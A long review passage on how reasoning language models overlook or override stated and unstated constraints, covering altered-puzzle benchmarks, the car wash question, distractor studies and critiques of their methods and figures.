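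Similar patterns appear outside mathematics. *MedEinst* (2026) examines medical cases in which a key piece of evidence should change the diagnosis, and sorts the errors of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B. In some traces, the key evidence never appears. In others, the model mentions it but gives the most likely diagnosis without testing it properly. In the cases closest to reasoning rigidity, advanced models such as GPT-5 invent a biological mechanism to make the contradictory evidence fit the wrong diagnosis.

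### Cutting the thinking short

If a trace drifts towards the old solution as it gets longer, stopping it early should help. Jang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B by setting a limit on the number of tokens. When the trace reached the limit, they added a sentence saying that time was short and that the model had to answer now. They ran the altered problems and the originals with the same limits. For AIME, the results were:

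| Token limit | Altered problems correct | Original problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| 6,000 | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| No forced stop | 29.6% | 72.8% |

The two columns move in opposite directions. The effect was smaller on MATH500, where the tightest limit raised accuracy on the altered problems from 30.6% to 42.0% and lowered it on the originals from 85.5% to 68.0%. A short limit is therefore not a general fix, because someone would have to know in advance which problems are the easy altered ones.

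Some thinking may still be better than none. The model scored 51.5% on the altered AIME problems at 2,000 tokens of thinking and 43.4% with thinking off, but this difference could be chance, since there were only 34 problems and the margins of error were about 7 points.

Forced answers also tend to understate the model's progress. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter thinking model that continued freely from the first 10% of a trace reliably reached the right answer on 70% of problems. When the researchers forced an answer at that point, it was right on only 34%. In one case, the forced answer was the result of the first step of a two-step calculation. Part of the fall on the original AIME problems may therefore come from the interruption.

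Other ways of limiting reasoning lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. On the altered MATH500 problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 26.5% at its low reasoning-effort setting to 37.5% at medium and 38.5% at high. (Its scores in the main comparison match the low setting, so that comparison probably shows it at its weakest.) Lee and colleagues tried stopping a trace when the model's internal activity changed abruptly and its confidence in the next token was above 90%. On a cleaned-up set of the altered mathematics problems, this cut the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 48% to 33%, and left Qwen3-4B unchanged at 57%. The researchers suggest that a model with high confidence at such a moment is often confident in the wrong solution.

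The benefit of stopping early depends on the model and on where the trace stops. The Qwen3-32B result shows that more thinking can lower accuracy on problems that a shorter trace would have solved, but it doesn't show that short traces are safer in general.

### Is assuming a typo reasonable?

A user who pastes in a famous problem with one strange detail may well have copied it wrongly, and a good tutor might solve the problem they probably meant. Jang and colleagues accept that attributing an odd condition to user error is not inherently wrong, and some of their problems make that interpretation more plausible. One of the examples they gave GPT-4o-mini to imitate when writing new variants has a long description of a regular 12-sided polygon, followed by an instruction to change it into a triangle before starting.

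To test the objection, they added a hint that the problem contained no typographical errors and that the model had to follow the instructions as given. They wrote three versions of the hint, based on the three patterns in the traces. These raised Qwen3-32B's score from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7% on the altered AIME problems, and from 30.6% to between 32.0% and 40.5% on the altered MATH500 problems. The most effective version did not lower its score on the original problems.

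More than half the answers were still wrong, and Jang and colleagues conclude that the rigidity persists. But with thinking off, the model had scored 43.4% on the altered AIME problems and 47.1% on the altered MATH500 problems. The best hint therefore recovered almost all of the accuracy lost to thinking on AIME, and about 60% of it on MATH500. Mistaken attempts to correct or reinterpret the question could explain a good part of this model's loss of accuracy with thinking on. The similar line tested by Yan and colleagues, in the previous section, raised scores by only about five points on average, so the size of the effect varies.

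Ignoring an explicit condition is hard to defend as a charitable reading of the user's question. Nobody types "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" by accident, and "permanently" is an odd word to add by mistake. A charitable reader would also tell the user about the correction, for example by saying "If you meant a fertile pair, the answer is 21", because "21" alone is a wrong answer to the question the user asked. The defence is stronger for the stranger mathematics problems, so a wrong answer there is weaker evidence of rigidity.

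Lee and colleagues tried their own hint, that an unusual condition was present and the model should not overinterpret. With it, the smallest of their three models scored 50.4% instead of 46.5%, a difference within the normal variation between runs. They had more success intervening during the trace. Their method detects sudden reversals in the model's internal activity, then inserts a question about whether the new direction is valid and grounded in the text, or whether there is a simpler way to look at the problem. This raised scores on the altered mathematics problems by 2 to 7 points. A reminder at the right moment may work better than one at the start, but with only 52 problems the evidence is slight.

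### Weak points in ReasoningTrap

Three of the six altered mathematics problems that the paper prints as samples have wrong reference answers. One is to find all real x with (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, given that x is not 1. The reference answer is "x = 3 or x = −1", but x = −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is x = 3.

In another, the letters a to i stand for the digits 1 to 9, used once each, with a to f consecutive, and the goal is to find the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The reference solution uses 2 to 7 for the first six and gets 2/72, or 1/36. Using 1 to 6 gives a smaller value, because 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, 1 × 4 × 6 = 24 and 7 × 8 × 9 = 504, so the fraction is 6/504, or 1/84. In the third, the goal is to find the least value of a + b, where b can be any number above 1. There is no least value, because b can always be a little closer to 1.

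Such mistakes can favour a careless solver, because a model that checks the denominator or tries every run of consecutive digits loses a point that a model stopping at the first plausible result may win. This could explain some of the drop with thinking on and some of the gain from cutting thinking short. Six samples are too few to estimate how common the mistakes are, but the mistakes make the mathematics results less reliable than the puzzle results.

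Lee and colleagues removed ambiguous, ill-defined and near-duplicate problems, leaving 52 of the 84 mathematics problems and 33 of the 80 puzzles. Qwen3-4B, in a version that always thinks, got only 57% of the remaining mathematics problems and 73% of the remaining puzzles right. The same model scored 95% on another set of altered problems drawn from the hardest level of MATH500, so a general lack of mathematical ability is unlikely to explain its errors. Lee and colleagues did not run their models with thinking off, so nobody can tell from their results whether the gap between thinking on and thinking off remains on the reduced set.

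The perception score also has problems. The judge is told to check whether any part of the output resembles any step of the correct solution. In the garage puzzle, the first step is that the garage is only partly full, so a trace could pass just by restating the question, as long traces often do at the start. Li and colleagues have since found that prompts can make models mention a hidden constraint much more often without making them better at telling when it applies. The 59% of Qwen3-32B's puzzle attempts scored as perceived but wrong is therefore best read as an upper limit on rigidity.

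The 15-paragraph limit adds to this. With thinking off, 15 paragraphs may cover the whole answer, but with thinking on they cover only the start of a long trace, so the judge scores different things in the two modes. OpenAI does not release the raw traces of o3-mini and o4-mini, so the judge presumably saw only their visible answers, which may be why o4-mini's perception score on the puzzles was just 40%. None of this affects plain accuracy, and the fall from 68% to 37% on the puzzles is far too large for margins of error of about 3.5 points to explain. But 80 variations on ten ideas are not 80 independent tests, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

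All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer work on other tasks suggests that thinking has a more favourable effect. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) changes one condition in a scientific calculation so that the standard method no longer applies. Turning reasoning on narrowed the gap between the original and altered tasks for every model, but did not close it. In the clearest case, seven of the nine configurations returned exactly the wrong numbers the researchers predicted from the standard method. The models still did not check whether the method applied, so they seem more likely to have missed the changed condition than to have noticed it and set it aside.

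In late 2026, models still notice a condition and then act against it, even when there is no famous puzzle whose answer they could be repeating. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a model that moves through a simple grid with walls, keys and doors, writing a short trace before each move. In three cases chosen as illustrations, the trace correctly reports that a direction is blocked, and the model then walks that way into the wall.

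## Unstated requirements and the car wash question

The car wash question omits its key constraint, that the car has to be at the car wash, whereas the rabbit puzzle at least contains the word "infertile". The question dates from 15 February 2026, when a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked: "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, although the right answer is to drive.

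### One question, 53 models

Four days later, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported a larger test for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one interface. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a reasoning field, with no other instructions. On a single try, 11 models chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk".

Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right. Ten tries leave a lot of uncertainty about any one model. A model that answers correctly 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of getting ten out of ten, and GPT-5, which got seven out of ten, could plausibly have a true success rate from about 35% to 93%.

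Opper also sells tools for adding context to prompts, and its write-up ends by recommending that approach. This commercial interest is a reason to discount the advice more than the scores, because readers can check the scores using the public prompt and the data from every run, which Opper offers for download.

A model could correctly choose to drive without reasoning that the car had to be at the wash. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose to drive when asked once, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the next ten tries it gave much the same argument but chose to walk every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned better, mentioning that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but it still chose to walk.

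The data company Rapidata gave about 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich says this beats 48 of the 53 models, but the count based on the published scores is 46.

### Could the question be about a short trip?

Some people object that the question is misleading, because asking whether to walk or drive normally implies that both are possible. A charitable listener might therefore assume that the person doesn't need to bring the car, perhaps because they want to check the queue or are starting a job there. On that reading, "walk" is good advice for a short trip.

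This reading is hard to defend because the original wording begins by saying that the person wants to wash their car. *The Car Wash Test*, a newsletter post, replies to the objection with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume that a speaker has mentioned anything unusual that matters. If the speaker mentions nothing unusual, listeners assume that the car is with its owner, that it can be driven, and that the owner wants it washed at the car wash.

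The human results mostly support this reply. A clear majority of people understood the question as intended, even though they had only two buttons and couldn't ask for details. But 28.5% chose to walk, which is a lot for a question that Wunderlich says any human gets right instinctively. Nobody recorded why they chose it. Some may have clicked at random, but 57% of participants would have had to do so to explain the whole 28.5%. So a fair number of people probably either chose to walk because the distance was short, as the models did, or read the question differently.

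The explanations that models give also count against the objection. If a model had assumed the trip was for some other errand, its explanation could mention that errand. Instead, the wrong answers in Wunderlich's test cite saving fuel, convenience and the environment. Jo found that about 70% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers treated the question as one about distance, and about 20% added environmental reasons. The remaining 10% acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One of these told the user to drive the car through the wash bay on arrival, as if the car would already be there.

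The objection therefore explains little of the models' failure on the original question. It applies more to some of researchers' later variants, because small changes in wording can make walking a reasonable answer.

### Thinking and newer models

Wunderlich's test includes a close comparison of thinking on and off, in which the reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 was right in eight tries out of ten and the non-reasoning version in none. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But across models, the ability to reason at length was neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro never, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model from early 2025, was right every time.

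Other comparisons are harder to interpret because Wunderlich used each provider's default settings, which enable different amounts of reasoning. GPT-5 scored seven out of ten and GPT-5.2 scored zero, a difference that may be due more to the settings than to the models. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a newsletter post from May 2026, reports that turning on reasoning made some systems worse on a similar question, but its clearest example is a single run of DeepSeek R1, so the evidence is anecdotal.

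There is little evidence on later models. Opper now runs public polls in which several models vote on a question, but the results below record only one vote per model. In one poll, Claude Opus 4.7 voted to walk and Gemini 3.1 Pro voted to drive. In Opper's *I want to wash my car* poll, five of six models voted to drive, including GPT-5.2, which had failed all ten tries in February.

The question is now well known, so a model can get the answer right by drawing on text about it. In a further session of Opper's *I want to wash my car*, Sonar Pro changed its vote from walk to drive after receiving the other models' answers, and it cited web pages that describe the question as an AI test. There seem to be no published results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, and a perfect score from any of them would be weak evidence of commonsense reasoning.

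### When a constraint only shifts the decision

Li and colleagues measured how much the unstated requirement influenced the answers of seven open-weight models, which a list of right and wrong answers cannot show. Developers of open-weight models publish the networks, so anyone can run them and read off the probabilities. The results here come from the current version of *The Model Says Walk*, which withdraws or qualifies several claims in the first version.

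The team wrote the car wash question in six phrasings, with the car wash 100 metres away. After each prompt they added "Final:" and computed the probability that the next word would be WALK or DRIVE. Their score is the difference between the two natural logarithms:

s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

If WALK and DRIVE are the only options, this is the log-odds of walking. Zero means that the two are equally likely, a positive score favours walking, and a negative score favours driving. The score converts back to a probability like this:

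probability of "walk" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

Log-odds turn multiplication into addition, which makes influences easy to compare. An influence that divides the odds of walking by about 12 lowers the score by 2.5, whatever the score was before.

Li and colleagues then varied the distance in 14 steps, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked the same models about going to a coffee shop. The coffee shop answer should depend on distance, because walking makes sense if the shop is close, but the car wash answer should be "drive" at every distance.

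If the need to bring the car settles the decision, the car wash score stays below zero however short the trip. If it only shifts the decision, the car wash score is roughly the coffee shop score minus some amount, and the model still outputs "walk" whenever the coffee shop score is larger than that amount.

The results look much more like a shift. In all seven models, the car wash score fell with distance much as the coffee shop score did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The table gives the scores at 10 metres, the average shift over all distances, and the shortest tested distance at which the model preferred to drive to the car wash.

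| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average shift | Drives to the car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

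GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to prefer driving in all six phrasings of the original question. The other six models preferred walking in all of them. Yet the requirement did not have an unusually large effect on GPT-OSS-120B. At 10 metres, its score for the coffee shop is +0.9, which is a 71% chance of "walk". Subtracting the average shift of 2.5 gives −1.6, or about 17%. (The measured score at that distance is −2.1, or about 11%, because the shift at 10 metres is a little larger than average.)

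An illustrative model that starts at +6, close to the score of Qwen3.5-27B, falls to +3.5 after the same shift of 2.5, which is still a 97% chance of "walk". The requirement divides the odds of "walk" by 12 in both cases, but it changes only the first model's answer. Qwen3-4B has the largest shift, enough to divide the odds by more than 20,000, but it still answers "walk" because its initial preference for walking is so strong.

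A right answer from GPT-OSS-120B is therefore poor evidence that it handles the requirement better than the other models do. Its success also did not carry over to Wunderlich's test, where it was right once in ten tries with slightly different wording and a different format.

A requirement can still shift a model's preferences enough to produce the right choice. Li and colleagues ran a similar test in which a cheaper business could not provide the service the person needed, and varied its price from $0 to $500. Five of six models preferred the business that could provide it at every price. In another test, the person had to get a large purchase home over distances from 50 metres to 50 kilometres, and four of six models chose correctly at every distance. The curves in these tests also often resembled their controls, but the requirement had shifted them far enough that the models usually chose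 correctly.

This result may not apply widely, for two reasons. First, the scoring method measures a model's preference before it has written any reasoning, and the same model might do better after reasoning at length. Second, Li and colleagues also repeated the distance test with a petrol station and a tyre shop, where the correct answers are less certain. A person could walk to a petrol station with a can. In the tyre shop question, the team counts "drive" as correct even though the car has a flat tyre, and their own benchmark uses driving on a flat tyre as an example of something one can't do.

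The best-known claim in the first version of the paper was that distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence on the answer as the goal of washing the car. The team calculated this ratio by replacing either the distance or the goal in the prompt and comparing how much the score changed. The edits behind the headline figure, which changed "100m" to "100km" and washing the car to buying a coffee, were hardly the same size.

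Blanking out the words instead lowered the ratio for Qwen3.5-27B from 9.2 to 2.5, and replacing them with vaguer wording lowered it to 1.2. For GPT-OSS-120B, the vaguer wording gave a ratio of 0.5, so the goal mattered twice as much as the distance. Li and colleagues now treat the ratio only as a rough ranking. The comparison with the coffee shop is stronger evidence because it does not depend on choosing two edits of equal size.

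### Which requirements models miss

The car wash question is one instance of a larger class. For the Heuristic Override Benchmark, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts about shopping, travel, work and other everyday matters, and gave them to 14 models ten times each. In 142 of the prompts, an attractive option such as the nearest, quickest or cheapest one conflicts with an unstated requirement. The rest are variants and controls. These are the average results on the 142, by the kind of requirement:

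| Requirement | Example | Average correct | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object must be present | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% | 29.4%–91.1% |
| The means must be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 70.0%–100% |
| A precondition must hold | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% | 84.1%–96.9% |
| The business must offer the service | A petrol station does not repair tyres | 83.9% | 73.9%–92.6% |
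| The steps or times must fit | The shop is already closed | 81.7% | 72.9%–90.0% |

Models answered most of these questions correctly but struggled most with those that require an object to be present. Llama 4 Scout was right 80.8% of the time overall but only 29.4% of the time on questions about presence. DeepSeek R1, which always reasons before it answers, got 57.8% of those right. The best result was 91.1%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap likely arises because the other kinds of prompt often mention the obstacle, such as a flat tyre or a closed shop, while the car wash question doesn't mention that the car is at home.

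The same pattern appears in CORE-100, a later and more carefully controlled set from the same team, which the section on test design covers.

The first version of the paper reported a worse headline result, that no model scored above 75%. That figure counted a prompt as correct only if all ten answers were right, and it covered all 500 prompts, including many where the requirement did not apply. According to the current version, that figure does not measure how well models override a misleading cue. Under the same rule, scores on the 142 relevant prompts range from 44.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

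The current version also reverses the first version's finding of no consistent relationship between stronger cues and lower accuracy. When Li and colleagues compared strong, medium and weak cues in the same 19 scenarios, average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the cue got weaker. This fits the distance test, in which the cue and the requirement have opposing effects on the answer.

The short-trip objection does apply to some of these variants. One of them gives only the distance from the person's front door to the car wash, 50 metres, and a choice between walking and driving. It doesn't mention wanting to wash a car, so someone who answers "walk" has not ignored anything in the prompt, but the answer key still lists "drive".

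*BrainBench* covers a wider range of trick questions, with five in each of 20 categories. Its questions about implicit physical constraints closely resemble the car wash question. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car across the street, and another asks whether to walk or sail to take a boat to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. The eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40% on this category, which tied for the lowest score of the 20. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini got none of these questions right. Some questions are less fair than others, since a boat that needs repair may not be fit to sail, and *BrainBench* has no formal human baseline to show which ones people find ambiguous.

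Thinking raised overall accuracy slightly, from 77.3% to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 70.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.4. Some categories improved by 20 points or more, but others got worse. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 26.7 points on questions that invite a naive mistake about physics.

These swings are based on too few answers to show much about when thinking hurts. The paper reports that each model answered every question ten times, but it also reports 300 answers per model, which would mean three times each. The category results fit the smaller number, because a change of 26.7 points is 4 answers out of 15.

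### Impossible tasks among distracting numbers

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) tested newer models on a related problem. It uses 1,145 requests for something that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, refuelling an electric car at a petrol station or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Each request includes numbers that could lead the model to start calculating. A response passes only if it points out the problem and does not then give a plan or result that assumes the problem away.

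Claude Opus 4.7 passed most often, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight of the twelve models passed less than 30% of the time. These scores are low partly by design. The team tested draft questions on a strong reasoning model, kept those it failed, and rewrote the others to hide the problem better. Wu and colleagues say the set exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

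Their most striking claim is that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising that the task was impossible. But the calculation leaves out every response in which the model recognised the problem and rightly refused. GLM-5.1 complied despite recognising the problem in 44.0% of all responses. The 86.2% figure implies that it recognised the problem too late, after starting on the numbers, in another 7%, and it rightly refused in 27.1%. So it recognised the problem in about 78% of responses and complied in about 56% of those. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same correction lowers the figure from 53.1% to about 17%. These are rough estimates, since the published rates for some models add up to more than 100%.

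Even 56% is a lot, and it resembles the reasoning rigidity described in the previous section. But ten of the twelve models more often missed the problem altogether. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, did the task without objecting in 31.1% of its responses.

Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it. For the cases where four models had recognised the problem but complied, they asked about the underlying fact without the task or the numbers. More than 90% of the new responses passed. That is unsurprising, because the team had selected cases where the model had already shown this knowledge. The test doesn't show whether models also had the knowledge in the larger group of cases where they never mentioned a problem.

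Pass rates also fell as requests contained more distracting numbers. This agrees with the results on cue strength, although requests with more numbers may also differ in other ways.

### A prompt that helped, until the prompt grew

If a model has the knowledge but does not use it in time, making it state the goal first might help. Jo tested this by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times under each of six conditions. With no other instructions, the model never answered "drive", and telling it to act as an expert advisor made no difference.

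Jo then added STAR, a framework that job candidates use to structure interview answers by describing the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. With this addition, the model got 17 out of 20 right.

Supplying the missing facts without STAR worked much less well. When the prompt said that the user was at home and that her Honda Civic was in the driveway, the score rose only to 6 out of 20. Combining STAR with these details raised it to 19, and adding further background about the trip raised it to 20.

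Jo attributes STAR's success to the task line. In all 17 correct answers, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in all three wrong ones it described the task as getting the person there. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that a model already likely to answer correctly also tends to write the task that way.

Whenever the model gave a wrong or unclear answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. Without STAR, the model corrected itself at least 95% of the time, so it had the knowledge that the car had to be there to be washed. But the follow-up question nearly gives the answer away. Jo also suggests that wrong answers with STAR are harder to correct, but this is based on only four failures, and the model corrected two of them.

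The success did not carry over to a real product. Jo develops InterviewMate, an interview coaching system whose prompt had grown to more than 60 lines, including STAR. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) compared this prompt with the original ten-line one on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking off. The short prompt gave 100 correct answers out of 100, while the long one gave none out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions, so it is unclear how much STAR contributed to the 100% score.

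Jo argues that the longer prompt, which included the instruction "Lead with specifics", made the model answer before it reasoned. In a separate trial, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through STAR, noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving, too late to change its opening answer.

The main results do not fit this account very well. If the reasoning had come too late, the constraint should still appear further down in the answers. But with the first profile, none of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. With the second, 7 of the 20 did, including only 2 of the 6 correct answers. The model seems mostly to have skipped the reasoning.

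Several things in the rest of the long prompt could explain the result. It limited answers to 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning. It also gave the model the role of a candidate in a job interview and added rules about quoting exact figures from the candidate's background. All of this changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether prompt length, the word limit, the role or the order of the answer made the results worse. Jo suggests next testing prompts of intermediate length and moving STAR to a different place in the prompt.

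## Constraints crowded out by other text

Jo's interview-coaching prompt changed many things at once, but other researchers have tested more directly whether extra text makes a model overlook what matters. A distractor is text in the prompt that doesn't affect the correct answer but may affect the model's answer. In the infertile rabbit puzzle, the prompt contains only the puzzle, so the model's tendency to answer 21 comes from training. An error caused by a distractor comes from the prompt, so deleting the distractor should restore the right answer if the model can otherwise do the task.

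The first tests used school arithmetic. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues made a test set called GSM-IC by adding irrelevant sentences to word problems. A year later, researchers at Apple introduced a similar set, GSM-NoOp, in their *GSM-Symbolic* paper. In one of its problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Small kiwis still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models of the time, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five and answered 185.

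Newer models do well on such items. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, July 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on the hardest part of GSM-IC, where the extra sentence shares the problem's topic and has numbers close to the right answer. Accuracy stayed high and barely changed as the models reasoned for longer, both there and on three ordinary arithmetic sets, MultiArith, ASDiv and GSM8K. But the traces stayed under 1,000 tokens even with prompts for longer reasoning, so these results provide little evidence about very long reasoning.

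### Counting two pieces of fruit

Gema and colleagues therefore wrote harder distractors around an easier question. A typical prompt begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always two, but one to five distractors separate the opening from the question. These are either statements full of numbers or snippets of Python code. In a version about a cat and a dog, one statement gives a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148 grams.

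The team varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one, they asked for it. Claude and the open-weight models got a token budget, a phrase such as "think harder" and an order to use every token, while OpenAI's models ran at their low, medium and high settings. In the other, they let each model decide how long to think, collected five answers to every question and sorted the five by length. They then compared the accuracy of the shortest answers with that of the second shortest, and so on. These are the results with numerical distractors:

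| Model | Accuracy as the requested length grew | Accuracy from the shortest to the longest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Fell by a similar amount |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 | Fell | Fell |
| DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Rose, then levelled off | Fell |
| o4-mini | Rose slightly with several distractors | Fell slightly |
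| o3 | Stayed near 100% | Fell slightly at most |

Only the Claude models clearly got worse when the prompt asked for more reasoning. With Python distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, while o3's improved. But o3's accuracy stayed below Opus 4's lowest, so a model that improves with longer reasoning is not necessarily the more reliable one.

To lower accuracy, the distractor also has to resemble the task. When the extra text was about cognitive biases, philosophy or the behaviour of language models, accuracy stayed nearly perfect, falling by at most about two percentage points.

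In the traces, the models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors and tried to find a use for everything in the prompt. This makes sense in most schoolwork, where every number in a problem usually has a purpose, but in these prompts it leads models to calculate things the user didn't ask for.

One variant separates the effect of distracting text from the effect of a familiar problem by imitating famous puzzles. For example, the model is told that there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of *n* share a birthday, and is asked how many rooms there are, to which the answer is one. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 often recognised the birthday paradox and began working through its mathematics. Adding distractors to these puzzles tended to raise accuracy when the prompt set the reasoning length, most of all for o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra text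 made the famous puzzle harder to recognise. If so, irrelevant text can help when the model would otherwise apply a memorised solution, though it can hurt when the model would otherwise just count.

### Does the extra length cause the errors?

Sorting answers by length cannot show that length causes errors. Suppose a model answers the fruit question five times. In three attempts it finds the answer at once, writes 200 tokens and is right. In the other two, it treats one of the probabilities as relevant, writes 2,000 tokens trying to fit it in, and is wrong. Length perfectly separates the right answers from the wrong ones, but treating the probability as relevant caused both the extra length and the errors. Cutting those two attempts off at 200 tokens might still have produced wrong answers.

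Comparing answers to the same question rules out the explanation that hard questions lead to both longer traces and more mistakes. Differences between attempts at the same question could still lead to both.

Gema and colleagues also tested the models on zebra puzzles, logic puzzles in which a list of clues determines, say, who lives in which house. Each clue is a constraint. When the team sorted answers by length, all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers. But when the team asked for longer reasoning, all three Claude models and o3-mini became more accurate overall, and most of the others showed no clear trend. The longest traces contained a lot of second-guessing and hypothesis testing, which could have caused the errors or been a sign that the model was already failing to solve the puzzle.

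Experiments where researchers set the thinking length give better evidence, because the researchers choose which attempts will be long. But an order in capital letters to use all the thinking tokens may also push a model to look for meaning in irrelevant numbers. To check this, the team told the models that they did not have to use the whole budget. The Claude models still got worse with numerical distractors, and Claude Opus 4 lost less accuracy with Python distractors, so the order can explain only part of the decline. The budget test on altered AIME problems, described earlier, also set the length and found that more thinking hurt, though for only one model.

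### Irrelevant documents and old chats

Real prompts often contain search results or earlier conversations that have nothing to do with the current question. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added such material to 2,766 questions from 11 existing tests, which cover finding facts in documents, reasoning, social bias and other alignment questions, and customer service with tools. Each question appeared in four forms:

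- on its own
- after randomly chosen documents
- after randomly chosen chats between other people and a chatbot
- after a "hard" distractor, which looks relevant but is no help

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the hard distractors, and the team discarded any that changed or gave away the answer. For the document questions, they used misleading passages that came with the original tests. The scores below are averages over the 11 tests, with all seven models reasoning before they answered:

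| Model | Question alone | Random documents | Random chats | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

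The drop of up to 80% that the paper's summary reports for state-of-the-art models comes from the last row, a small model that was already weak. The paper's use of the harmonic mean also makes the drop larger, because a single very low score can drag that average down, and this model's score on one customer service test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average of the same scores, the model's loss is about 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 29% instead of 38%.

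That is still a large loss, and its size varies by test. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 84% to 33% on questions that combine facts from several documents, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition mathematics, where the distractors were much shorter. Few of the 11 tests depend on a single constraint, so the results show that irrelevant text can crowd out useful information in general, but not how often it crowds out a constraint.

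The content of the distractor seems to matter more than its length. As the distractor became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and reasoning traces grew longer, but longer distractors did not produce longer output. Mixing several kinds of distractor also hurt performance more than using one kind of the same total length.

Lee, Jo and colleagues then repeated the test of sorting five answers by length. Without distractors, the results were mixed, and on two of the tests the longer answers were more accurate. With hard distractors, longer answers were less accurate for every model on every test they tried. The pattern is consistent, but this method has the weakness described above. (The team also measured how much attention the models paid to distractors, which a later section covers.)

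Training worked better than changing the prompt, which barely helped. With hard distractors, reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 24.6 to 31.5. Adding a reward for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4. This second gain is small, but it is consistent with the earlier concern about rewards based only on whether the answer is right.

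### Instructions far back in the conversation

In a long conversation, earlier messages that were useful when the user wrote them can become distractors. Even when all the text is relevant, a model may use information less well as the text grows. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on agents that work through long tasks, cites a 2025 study by Du and colleagues that found performance losses of 13.9% to 85% even though all the relevant information was still present.

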